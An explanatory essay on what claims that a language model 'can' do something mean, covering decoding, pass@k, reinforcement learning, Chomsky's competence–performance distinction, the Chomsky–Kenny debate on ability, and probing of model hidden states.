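# Competence, performance and ability: what it means to say that a language model can do something

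## How a language model answers, and why "it can" is unclear

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and writes new text by drawing from those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People mostly describe these models by what they can do, such as prove a theorem, fix a bug or plan a cyberattack. Linguistics and philosophy have older ways of thinking about such claims. Linguists separate competence, the internal knowledge that explains a capacity, from performance, which is what a speaker produces on a particular occasion. Philosophers ask what it takes to have an ability that one isn't using. Both approaches were developed with humans in mind and are hard to apply to language models, because a model's answer to the same question can be right on one run and wrong on the next.

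Suppose researchers collect many independent answers from a model to a hard mathematics problem, and 2% of them are correct. They then train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and afterwards 80% are correct. It is unclear whether the model could solve the problem before this extra training, because it usually failed but sometimes wrote a correct solution without help.

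### From probabilities to text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. From the sequence of tokens so far, it calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary, using constants, called weights, that come from training. A standard function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Nothing is random up to this point, because the same weights and the same sequence give the same probabilities, apart from rounding differences. A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks one token and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model repeats the calculation on the longer sequence, and the process continues until decoding picks a token that marks the end of the answer or the answer reaches a length limit.

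The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it (Karan and Du, 2025, *Reasoning with Sampling*). This makes any particular long text very improbable. A solution of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99, comes up about once in 23,000 samples. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time usually does so through a great many different correct texts, whose small probabilities add up to that 2%.

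The decoding method affects which tokens a model can produce. Suppose the model gives three candidates for the next token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. It does this by raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Truncated sampling discards the least probable tokens before drawing. The common version, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the third candidate can never appear, even though its probability is 0.2.

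Greedy decoding does not always find a model's most probable answer, let alone its best one. Suppose a model's answers are two tokens long, with probability 0.4 on AB and 0.2 on each of BA, BB and BC. The first token is B with probability 0.6, so greedy decoding takes B and ends up with an answer half as probable as AB. (Karan and Du use a similar example to show that low temperature does not simply favour likely texts.) The choice of decoding method can also change benchmark scores. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. With the same weights, it scored 16.67% with greedy decoding and averaged 10.00% with sampling at temperature 0.6. That is five problems out of thirty against an average of three, and the greedy score comes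 from a single run, so I would not put much weight on the size of the gap.

### What prompting and training change

Prompting changes the sequence that the model continues, but not the model's weights. Even very small changes can affect its answers. Zhang and colleagues forced the same model to begin every answer with the word "Alright" and let it write the rest. Its average score over 120 AIME problems rose from 10.00% to 13.23%. A version they had trained by reinforcement learning scored 19.32%, so one word recovered about 35% of the gain from training. However, they took the word from the trained model, which habitually begins its answers that way. Someone with only the original model would have had little reason to try it.

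In fine-tuning, developers continue training a model on chosen examples, adjusting its weights so that those examples become more probable. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, solved none of 164 short programming problems with one attempt at each. After fine-tuning on public code, it solved 28.8% of them.

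Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but the model generates the examples itself. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form in which the model produces several answers to a problem and an automatic checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The update then makes the rewarded answers more probable and the others less so.

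If training draws 8 answers each time it reaches the 2% problem, as Yue and colleagues did in some of their runs, about 15% of those attempts will include at least one correct answer for the update to reinforce. On a problem that the model never solves, the checker has no correct answer to reward. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes more frequent what it could already produce.

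### Success rate and pass@k

The success rate, p, is the probability that one sampled answer to a given problem is correct under given background conditions. Background conditions are the parts of the test setup outside the model, such as the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it, the decoding settings, the length limit and any filters on the output. The same model weights can therefore have different success rates on the same problem under different conditions.

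In the running example, p rises from 0.02 to 0.80. The example is invented, but low success rates on single problems are not unusual. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that one of their models solves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

Researchers often allow a model several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives

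pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A second measure is the probability that all k samples are correct, which is p^k. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide by the company's engineers, calls this pass^k and recommends it where users need the same result every time. The two measures for the running case are as follows.

| Samples (k) | At least one correct, p = 0.02 | At least one correct, p = 0.80 | All correct, p = 0.02 | All correct, p = 0.80 |
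| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 80% | 2% | 80% |
| 10 | 18.3% | over 99.9% | about 0 | 10.7% |
| 50 | 63.6% | about 100% | about 0 | 0.001% |
| 256 | 99.4% | about 100% | about 0 | about 0 |

Training makes a very large difference with one sample, but with 256 samples the models before and after training differ by less than one percentage point.

The formula needs p, and in practice nobody knows p. Testers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and could put c/n in its place, but Chen and colleagues show that this gives a biased estimate (on average it comes out too low). Their alternative asks what share of all possible groups of k samples, taken from the n, contains at least one correct answer:

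1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 4 correct answers in 200 samples and k = 100, the formula gives 93.9%, while the naive substitution gives 86.7%. Both calculations require the samples to be independent draws from the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states this condition explicitly because some evaluations of coding systems have broken it by counting the test cases within one submission as separate attempts.

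Published scores are usually averages over many problems. A model that scores 50% may have an even chance on every problem, or it may always solve half of them and never the rest. Given ten attempts at each problem, the first model would solve 99.9% of them and the second would still solve 50%. The AIME results of Zhang and colleagues look more like the second pattern. If their base model had a 10% chance on each problem, it should have solved about 81% of them within 16 attempts, but it solved 30%.

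A high pass@k also doesn't mean that a user would get the right answer. Chen and colleagues note that the measure relies on an oracle, something that already knows which of the k answers is correct. With 100 samples per problem, one of their models produced at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems. When they picked a single program by the model's own average token probabilities, without running the tests, it worked for 44.5% of them. Someone with 256 answers to the mathematics problem probably has about five correct ones, but still has to work out which they are.

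### The questions inside "can it?"

"Could it solve the problem before?" runs together at least five questions, and the running case answers them differently.

The model has done the task at least once, provided somebody drew enough samples. A tester who drew 16 samples, as Zhang and colleagues did for each problem in their main comparison, would see no success about 72% of the time. A long run of failures can also mislead because the task itself may be broken. Anthropic's engineers consider this the usual explanation when one of today's strongest models fails every one of many trials.

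Whether a model can do something also depends on what counts as doing it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for correct final answers reached by faulty reasoning, and proposes counting only samples in which the reasoning is also correct. How often this changes the verdict is an empirical question. Yue and colleagues read the answers to 25 school-level problems that their base model solved less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them found at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. The objection doesn't affect the running case, which stipulates correct solutions.

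The 2% figure comes from one set of background conditions, so it doesn't settle whether the model would do it if someone asked well. Another prompt might raise the figure to 30% with the same weights, or perhaps no prompt would. Finding out requires trying other prompts, and a failed search doesn't prove much, since the prompt that works may be as unobvious as "Alright".

A model that answers correctly 2% of the time is not reliable. Whether 80% is reliable enough depends on the use, because the chance of three correct answers in a row is only 51%.

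A success rate is weak evidence about whether a model has, internally, what it needs to solve a problem. Suppose one model gets a single decisive step right one time in fifty and makes no mistakes elsewhere. A second model has to complete 37 steps and gets each one right nine times in ten. Both solve the problem in about 2% of samples. It seems natural to say that the second model has everything it needs but keeps making mistakes, while the first mostly lacks the one idea that matters, but we can't distinguish them by their success rates.

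The model could be trained to do it, since the training worked. But we can infer little from this about the model's earlier state, since the base model that solved no programming problems could be trained too, and a person who knows no Finnish can learn it.

### Who needs the answer

What researchers who study training report depends on what they mean by "can". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explicitly adopts the rule that if pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k does not change, training has only moved probability among solutions that the base model already produced. By that rule, the model in the running case could solve the problem all along. A researcher who meant reliable success by "can" would report a new ability from the same data.

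The ambiguity is also a practical problem for evaluators. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) criticise the field for using "capability", "skill" and "ability" interchangeably and confusing all of them with test scores. This does little harm on a leaderboard, but it matters more when the task is dangerous, because someone who wants to do harm can ask 256 times if they have some way to tell which answer works. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' testing practices, mentions pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would fail all five attempts about nine times in ten.

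Regulators use the word "capable" in law. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. The Act's heavier duties concern systemic risk. A statement among the *AI Act Documents*, by people who drafted the safety chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice, describes capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models as the core of that concept.

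According to the Future of Life Institute, the Code also requires signatories to use elicitation methods that keep the risk of underestimating a model low. Elicitation means changing the conditions of a test so that an ability the model is thought to have shows in its output. The Code's examples include better prompts, tools, more computation per answer and fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, a company that follows the Code may have to count as a capability something the original model would not have done under any prompt.

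## Competence and performance in linguistics

We can infer little about what is inside a language model from a low success rate, and linguists have long had a similar problem with people. People who know their language perfectly well still misspeak, lose track of long sentences and change their minds halfway through, so a linguist can't simply infer what they know from a recording of what they say.

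In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Most of this knowledge is unconscious. English speakers easily turn "The dog in the corner is hungry" into "Is the dog in the corner hungry?", but few could state the rule, which treats "the dog in the corner" as one unit and moves the "is" that follows it to the front. The philosopher Anthony Kenny uses this example in *To Mind via Syntax*, a lecture on Chomsky's work, to show how abstract such rules are.

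Chomsky calls an explicit system of these rules a generative grammar. It assigns a structure to each of the infinitely many sentences of a language. It does not describe the steps by which a speaker puts a sentence together, and it may contradict what speakers report about their own usage.

To isolate competence, Chomsky imagines an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly, lives in a community where everyone speaks alike, and is unaffected by memory limits, distractions or errors. Only this speaker's performance would directly reflect competence, because what real speakers say also depends on factors such as memory and attention.

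The distinction gives linguists two scales for judging a sentence. A sentence is grammatical if the rules of the language generate it, and acceptable if people find it natural and understand it at once. Chomsky's example "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up" is grammatical but clumsy. Conversely, English speakers understand "the child seems sleeping" even though it is ungrammatical.

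### Sentences inside sentences

Centre embedding, which places one clause in the middle of another, shows how far the two scales can come apart:

- The dog barked.
- The dog that the cat scratched barked.
- The dog that the cat that the neighbours adopted scratched barked.

One rule is enough to build all three. A noun phrase can be "the" plus a noun, or it can be "the" plus a noun, followed by "that", another noun phrase and a verb. Since the longer form contains a noun phrase, the rule can apply again to that noun phrase, and there is no limit on how many times this can happen.

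Listeners do stop, usually at about three clauses. They have to hold each noun in memory until its verb arrives, and the verbs arrive in reverse order. When they hear "adopted", they are still holding "dog", "cat" and "neighbours". "The neighbours adopted the cat that scratched the dog that barked" has the same three clauses and causes no trouble, so the number of clauses isn't the problem.

Chomsky argues that no particular rule of English grammar could forbid the third sentence. Limiting how often a rule can apply would not be enough, because sentences can become just as hard to follow when several different rules apply once each.

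Miller and Chomsky, in *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), attribute the difficulty of understanding self-embedded sentences to limited memory. They describe a device that stores the rules of a grammar and has limited working space. For a simplified class of grammars, they show that a device with room for m levels of self-embedding can understand every sentence up to that depth. Increasing m lets the device understand deeper sentences with the same rules, but no finite m is enough for all of them.

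Miller and Chomsky then compare M with a second device, M*, built to handle only the sentences that M can manage. The two behave identically, but M improves when it gets more memory, without further instruction, while M* has to be redesigned. They make the same point about arithmetic. A person who knows the rules perfectly may be unable to work out 4,827 × 396 in their head and yet get it right on paper, which extends their memory without adding to their knowledge of the rules. They conclude that only devices like M are relevant to psychology, since only these explain why memory aids help.

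Pencil and paper help with the sentence about the dog, because a reader can pair the innermost noun with the first verb and work outwards. This is good evidence for the memory account, but it isn't decisive, because people can do many things on paper that are not part of their grammar. For instance, they can write a sentence backwards, though no known language forms its questions that way. According to Kenny, Chomsky thought that humans might decipher a Martian language with alien rules by treating it as a mathematical puzzle, and someone who untangles a deeply nested sentence might be solving a puzzle too. However, the pairing that readers work out on paper for three clauses is the same one they already make without paper for two, which favours the grammatical explanation.

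### Why one result settles little

The argument that failure need not show a lack of competence has three premises:

1. What people do on an occasion depends on their competence and on other things, such as memory, attention and motivation.
2. Any of these other things can make people fail while their competence is intact.
3. People who lack the competence can fail in the same way.

So a failure does not, by itself, show that the competence is missing. Centre embedding supports the second premise, provided that memory is the cause of the difficulty.

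A different argument covers success:

1. A competence such as grammar applies to indefinitely many cases, but a test contains only finitely many.
2. Something other than the competence, such as a memorised list or a copied answer, can produce correct responses to any finite set of cases.

Success on a test does not by itself show that the competence is present, because M* would pass any test of sentences that M can handle.

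Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate the two arguments with a student who cheats in an exam and a student who knows the material but fails from anxiety. They call this two-way independence of competence and performance a double dissociation. Exams are still useful, because a teacher who suspects cheating can set new questions, and one who suspects nerves can repeat the exam in a quieter room. Each teacher changes the suspected cause and checks whether the result changes, much as Miller and Chomsky do when they give M more memory.

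### Is knowing a language an ability?

Knowing English naturally seems to mean being able to speak and understand it. In 1965 Chomsky wrote that knowledge of a language involves an "implicit ability to understand indefinitely many sentences", but he later argued strongly that such knowledge is not an ability.

In *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, a lecture from 1986, Chomsky gives two reasons to distinguish knowing a language from being able to use it. First, ability can grow while knowledge stays the same, as when someone takes a public speaking course and becomes better at using English without learning anything new about the language. Second, ability can disappear while knowledge remains. Suppose Parkinson's disease takes away a man's ability to speak and understand English, and the drug L-Dopa restores it. If knowing English were the ability to use it, he would have lost his knowledge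 and regained it from a drug, with no new exposure to the language. Chomsky finds this absurd and concludes that the man knew English throughout. He adds that the medical details don't matter, because the case only has to be possible.

Kenny had already answered an earlier version of the argument, about a patient with a brain injury. *Grammars as objects of knowledge* (Tsohatzidis, 2020) reprints the exchange. Kenny agrees that the patient still knows English, but says that the patient also keeps the ability to speak it and has only temporarily lost the power to exercise that ability. In his view, the concept of a capacity to use English has "exactly the same fuzzy edges" as the concept of knowing it, so the example can't show that the two differ.

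Chomsky replies that Kenny has invented a new concept, which Chomsky calls "K-ability", and given it all the properties of knowledge, so the claim that knowledge is K-ability is true but uninteresting.

Tsohatzidis takes Kenny's side. A sleeping footballer can't exercise the ability to play, but nobody thinks that footballers lose their skill every night and regain it every morning. So ordinary language separates having an ability from being able to exercise it. Tsohatzidis takes Chomsky to deny this, but in the 1986 lecture Chomsky grants that a swimmer whose arms and legs are tied still has the ability to swim, though he thinks the patient's case is entirely different. The footballer example still supports Kenny's view, because sleep, unlike being tied up, is a condition of the person's own body and brain. But it doesn't settle how serious such a condition can become before we should say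 that the ability is gone.

The public-speaking case needs a separate answer, since the student exercises the ability freely both before and after the course. A defender of Kenny could say that the course improves the ability to address an audience but doesn't change the more basic ability that makes up knowing English. Chomsky would presumably call this basic ability K-ability again.

Chomsky has a better argument, based on how the drug works. The same dose would restore English to an English speaker and Japanese to a Japanese speaker, so the drug can't be supplying the language. Something specific to English must have survived in the English-speaking patient. Kenny had objected that Chomsky also thought a "Spanish pill" was possible, which would give Spanish to someone who had never learned it. If a pill can create knowledge, recovery after taking a drug doesn't prove that the knowledge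 was there all along. Chomsky answers that L-Dopa is not an "English pill", because which language comes back depends on the patient.

Kenny can accept that something survived the patient's illness. In *The Metaphysics of Mind* (1989) he separates an ability from its vehicle, the physical structure that gives its possessor the ability. Alcohol is the vehicle of whisky's power to intoxicate, but that power is not another ingredient of the whisky. The brain structures that outlast the patient's illness would likewise be the vehicle of his English. A complete description of them would explain how he is able to speak English, but on Kenny's view knowing English would still be the ability, not the structures. For Chomsky, knowing the language is having those structures in the right state, and the linguist's grammar is an abstract description of them.

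The two views should give different answers when the vehicle exists but the person has never used it. Tsohatzidis imagines a child who suffers brain damage a few weeks after birth and, as a result, cannot speak, understand or think in any language before dying at ten. The child's language centres nevertheless look as well developed as anyone else's. He considers it obvious that this child never knew English. But Chomsky also thinks that children need to hear a language before their brains can settle on it, and it is hard to see how this child's brain could have settled on English rather than Japanese. If we stipulate that it did, so that a drug would have enabled the child to speak English the same day, it is much less obvious that the child never knew English.

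Competence can be an ability and still be distinct from performance. Kenny accepts the distinction and describes competence as the speaker's ability to understand and produce sentences. His example of counting shows that an ability can extend far beyond what a person ever does with it. Anyone who has learned the English number words can name infinitely many numbers, including "a billion billion billion and one", though nobody will ever name them all.

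### Can evidence count against a competence?

Critics suspect that the concept of competence protects a theory from refutation, because the linguist credits speakers' grammar when they handle a sentence correctly and blames memory when they fail. Chomsky's views lend this suspicion some support. He doubts that anyone will find a reliable test for whether a sentence is grammatical, relies heavily on native speakers' intuitions (often the linguist's own), and says that any proposed test must first agree with those intuitions in clear cases.

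The usual reply is that a grammar makes predictions once it is combined with a theory of performance. The memory account predicts that people will struggle with nested sentences but have little trouble with versions that branch in one direction, and this is roughly what happens. In a 1964 experiment by George Miller and Stephen Isard, people's recall fell sharply when a sentence had more than one embedded clause. If paper and unlimited time did not help people with nested sentences, that would be evidence against the account.

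Some of the explanation does look ad hoc. Chomsky reports that sentences are especially hard when the inner and outer clauses are of the same type, as in the example about the dog, and he admits that limited memory alone doesn't predict this. He suggests that listeners can't easily start a procedure for analysing one kind of phrase while they are still in the middle of that same procedure. This is plausible, but it needs evidence beyond the observation that prompted it, because a claim about competence is only as testable as the accompanying account of what interferes with performance.

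Another objection accepts the predictions but questions whether they show anything about what is inside the speaker. Tsohatzidis points out that innumerable rule systems would predict the same sentences, and that artificial neural networks can produce behaviour that fits a rule without consulting any stored statement of it. The philosopher Michael Devitt goes further, arguing that linguistics should study what speakers produce and leave the study of their competence to others. Barry Smith replies in *Why We Still Need Knowledge of Language* that Devitt has not shown that the two studies can be separated. Chomsky answers that something in the brain must distinguish English speakers from Japanese speakers, and that science can find out what it is. That seems right, but it doesn't show that what science finds will look like a list of rules.

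### What the ideal speaker leaves out

Dell Hymes, an American anthropologist and linguist, objected in *On Communicative Competence* (1972) that Chomsky's ideal speaker would not know how to get by in any real community. Children learn which sentences are grammatical, but also when to speak, to whom and how. A dinner guest who answers "Yes" to "Can you pass the salt?" and goes on eating has made no grammatical mistake, but has failed to treat the question as a request.

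Hymes wanted a theory of competence to cover four things about an utterance: whether the language allows it, whether people can manage it with the means they have, whether it suits the situation, and whether anyone actually says such things. The language allows the sentence about the dog, the cat and the neighbours, but people can't manage it. On this broader view, the dinner guest lacks part of a competence, though his competence is intact on the 1965 definition.

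Chomsky had already rejected the complaint that his approach neglects performance. He said that the only real progress on performance, outside the study of speech sounds, had come from work that began with a grammar. Later, in *Rules and Representations* (1980), he recognised a "pragmatic competence" alongside grammatical competence. He thus accepted that knowing how to use a language is also knowledge, without accepting that one theory should cover both.

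Psychologists extended the distinction beyond language. Millière and Rathkopf, following the psychologist Chaz Firestone, apply it to cognitive capacities in general. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror may still fail to touch a mark it sees on its body because it doesn't care about the mark. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way.

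Millière and Rathkopf also offer a definition without the word "knowledge", to avoid assuming that only humans can have competence. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard. Competence in this sense is closer to what Kenny calls ability than to the structure Chomsky had in mind.

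The distinction between competence and performance also requires someone to decide which conditions are ideal. Chomsky could set memory limits aside because he was studying grammar, but a psychologist who asks how many digits a person can remember can't, because the test measures that limit. There is not yet agreement on which limits to set aside for language models. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that some critics use the distinction to dismiss the models as irrelevant to linguistic theory.

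## Where competence would lie in a language model

Critics point out that a base model learns to predict text people have written, slips included, and that such text is, in Chomsky's terms, a record of performance. The philosopher Gabe Dupre argues that if human competence differs from human performance as much as Chomsky's followers believe, a system that learns to imitate performance will probably not acquire the competence behind it. Millière replies that many linguists think the gap is much smaller. The case for a large gap also rests partly on the claim that nobody could learn a grammar just from hearing sentences, and language models may turn out to be counterexamples to that claim.

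This dispute is about whether models can teach us anything about people. Even if a model had learned a grammar quite unlike ours, we could still ask whether its output always shows what it has learned.

### The case against a distinction

The linguist Roni Katzir writes of language models that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy (2023) reconstruct his reasoning in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. A model always calculates the same probabilities from the same text, so it has no equivalent of a tired speaker who would get the sentence right on a second try. One could add that a language model, unlike Miller and Chomsky's device, has no obvious working space separate from its rules that could explain a failure.

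But a deterministic system can still fail for different reasons. A pocket calculator with a faulty display may work out a sum correctly and show the wrong digits.

Models may also contain something like a grammar. Millière describes work by Marks and colleagues (2024), who found that fewer than 100 internal components accounted for much of the subject–verb agreement in a small model, Pythia-70M. Early layers detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Other components detect the start of an intervening phrase and carry the subject's number past it, and the final layers then make a matching verb more likely. Nobody wrote this mechanism as a rule, but it serves a grammatical function, and other parts of the model could interfere with it.

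Millière suggests that the closest thing models have to human performance errors may be interference, in which one mechanism in a model overrides a correct result from another. Researchers trained a small network on clock arithmetic, and it first memorised answers, then developed a general method, and finally lost the memorised answers. In the middle phase it had both, so on a new sum the memorised part could have overridden a correct result from the general method.

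### Sentence probabilities and prompted answers

Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance in how it responds to prompts. To find out whether a model has learned that "every child" takes a singular verb, a tester can ask it whether "Every child have studied" is good English, or compare the probabilities it gives to that sentence and to "Every child has studied". Two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail like this are called a minimal pair.

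Hu and Levy compared the methods on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 series and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI. The grammar tests used 735 minimal pairs. In one version the model judged each sentence alone, and in another it chose the better of the two. Comparing probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as asking the model. Models that did better than chance were more accurate when they saw both sentences than when they judged each one alone. The less a question resembled ordinary word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't show that the model hasn't learned the grammar.

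The same idea applies outside grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can track another person's mistaken belief. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

However, a sentence can be improbable without being ungrammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why minimal pairs help. In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to want to express that message, P(m), and on whether they make a mistake in doing so. If ε is the chance of a mistake and there are K equally likely mistakes, then roughly:

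P(correct sentence) = P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(one particular wrong version) = P(m) × ε / K

With ε at 1% and K at 10, the correct sentence is 990 times as probable as the wrong one, however common or rare the message is, because P(m) cancels out when both sentences express the same message. If the correct sentence instead expressed a message 10,000 times rarer, it would be about a tenth as probable as the wrong version of the common message. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom talk about several moons.

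Some critics object that people can judge one sentence without comparing it to another, so if probability reveals grammatical knowledge, there should be a cut-off that separates good sentences from bad. On Hu and colleagues' account, we shouldn't expect a cut-off, and in their data from 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, probability did poorly at separating good sentences from bad when they weren't compared in pairs. This answers the objection about the cut-off, but the tester still has to build each pair and know which sentence is correct. The comparison shows that a model is sensitive to a grammatical difference, not that it can tell whether a given sentence is grammatical.

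A more basic problem is that Hu and Levy's two measurements are of the same kind. They scored a prompted answer by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the question. The model does the same calculation with the same weights in both cases, and only the preceding text differs. Katzir could explain the results without appealing to hidden competence, by saying that the model is good at continuing English but bad at judging it.

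Whether he would be right depends on where the judgements come from. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models to see whether a model's answers predict its own sentence probabilities better than those of another model with nearly the same knowledge. They found no sign of this. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) offers one interpretation, that models judge sentences using a separate body of factual knowledge, much as someone might know a bread recipe. It also warns that the evidence consists of null results. If this interpretation is correct, a wrong judgement reflects a gap in that separate knowledge rather than a failure to express what the probabilities contain, and Hu and Levy's distinction is between two competences.

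In Hu and Levy's own results, GPT-3.5 scored 0.6 on Chinese minimal pairs by direct probability and 0.8 when they asked it which of the two sentences was better. If the probabilities are the model's competence, its performance exceeded its competence. Hu and Levy suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English, needed more Chinese text around the sentence. That is plausible, but it means that sentence probabilities also depend on test conditions.

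### Internal states and answers

Another proposal is to look for competence inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state, for every token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from these numbers. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the hidden states contain information about that property.

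He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, applied this to minimal pairs. They tested base and chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen. The chat versions had been through instruction tuning (training to follow requests). The probe had to tell acceptable from unacceptable sentences using the hidden state at the last token. On syntax it scored 97%, while the models' prompted answers scored 56.1%, not much better than guessing. Direct probabilities generally scored in between. The chat versions answered questions about grammar considerably better than the base versions, but probes did about equally well on both. He, Nie and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves performance and leaves competence almost unchanged.

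The comparison between base and chat models is good evidence that the answers improved for some reason other than new grammatical information in the hidden states. The 97% is harder to interpret because the probe learned from a large set of labelled sentences, while the model was only asked a question. To correct for this, He and colleagues also trained probes on random numbers, a different set for each sentence, and lowered the real score if these probes did better than chance. This correction can detect a probe that memorises sentences but not one that relies on telltale words, because the random numbers contain no information about words.

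*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a check of this kind. The researchers asked whether models register what a user's request requires before they start to answer. Each request had three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. The researchers trained probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others. They also described the labels to each model, gave it four examples and asked it to classify the same 920 requests. An answer counted as correct only if all three labels were right. Random guessing would achieve this 12.5% of the time.

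| Model | Probe | Model's own answer | Probe, misleading wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 68.04% | 60.45% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.50% | 59.67% | 62.27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.78% | 69.46% | 60.91% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.50% | 54.35% | 58.18% |

Classifiers given only the text of the requests scored 83% to 86%, higher than any of the four models' own answers. The best classifier scored about 18 points above Llama's answers, and the probe scored 26 points above them, so much of the probe's advantage may come from having 1,600 labelled examples when Llama had four.

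The last column of the table is better evidence that the hidden states contain more than the text-only classifiers can pick up. It covers 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock", which already states the number asked for. On these requests, the text-only classifiers fell to 36–39%, well below the probes.

The gap also varied by label. Llama's answers were nearly as accurate as the probe on whether a request changes something (98.04% against 99.24%), but much less accurate on whether it needs outside information (78.80% against 97.28%). Choo and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt might elicit the labels the models failed to give.

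### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe may find information in a language model that has no influence on the model's answer. Similarly, a radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't use the information in her bones when she tells someone how old she is.

Researchers can test this by changing the hidden state and watching the output. For subject–verb agreement the procedure, known as causal probing, is as follows:

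1. Train a probe to tell whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.
2. Run the model on "The dog near the trees" and stop at a chosen layer.
3. Change the hidden state just enough for the probe to read "plural".
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether "bark" has become more probable relative to "barks".

If deleting information from one of a model's layers changes the model's output, the later layers respond to that information. An unchanged output is harder to interpret. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, discuss experiments on BERT, an earlier model that fills in missing words, in which researchers deleted the information that a simple probe could read. Later layers often recovered it, probably because BERT also stored it in a form that the probe couldn't detect.

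A model can also use the wrong information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the finding that BERT, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, relied partly on whether the two contained the same words. By that rule, "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge". This overlap does influence BERT's answer, but relying on it isn't competence in logic.

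Davies and colleagues therefore define competence by which information a model uses. In "orangutans, a genus of apes, are primates", the verb depends on the number of the subject, not on the phrase between the commas. A competent model's choice of verb should change when researchers alter its representation of the subject's number, and stay the same when they alter its representation of the inserted phrase. Davies and colleagues score a model from 0 to 1 by how closely its predictions match those of a correct causal description of the task over many such changes. This definition is the most precise, but it requires knowing in advance which properties matter. That is feasible for verb agreement but much harder for a mathematics problem with many possible solutions.

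How often probes find information that a model uses is an empirical question. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied it in four models and for 50 concepts. They treat the hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, push it in the direction associated with a concept, and measure how much more probable words for that concept become. For small pushes,

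effect ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the output responds to movement in that direction. The response is strongest when the context already makes words for the concept fairly probable but not certain. Alignment is how much the movement favours those words over others.

Typically, the output was sensitive to only about 1% of the available dimensions. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the most influential directions, accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes were also 17% to 118% better at steering the model's text towards a concept, depending on the model. Ordinary probes had evidently picked up much information that the later layers mostly did not use.

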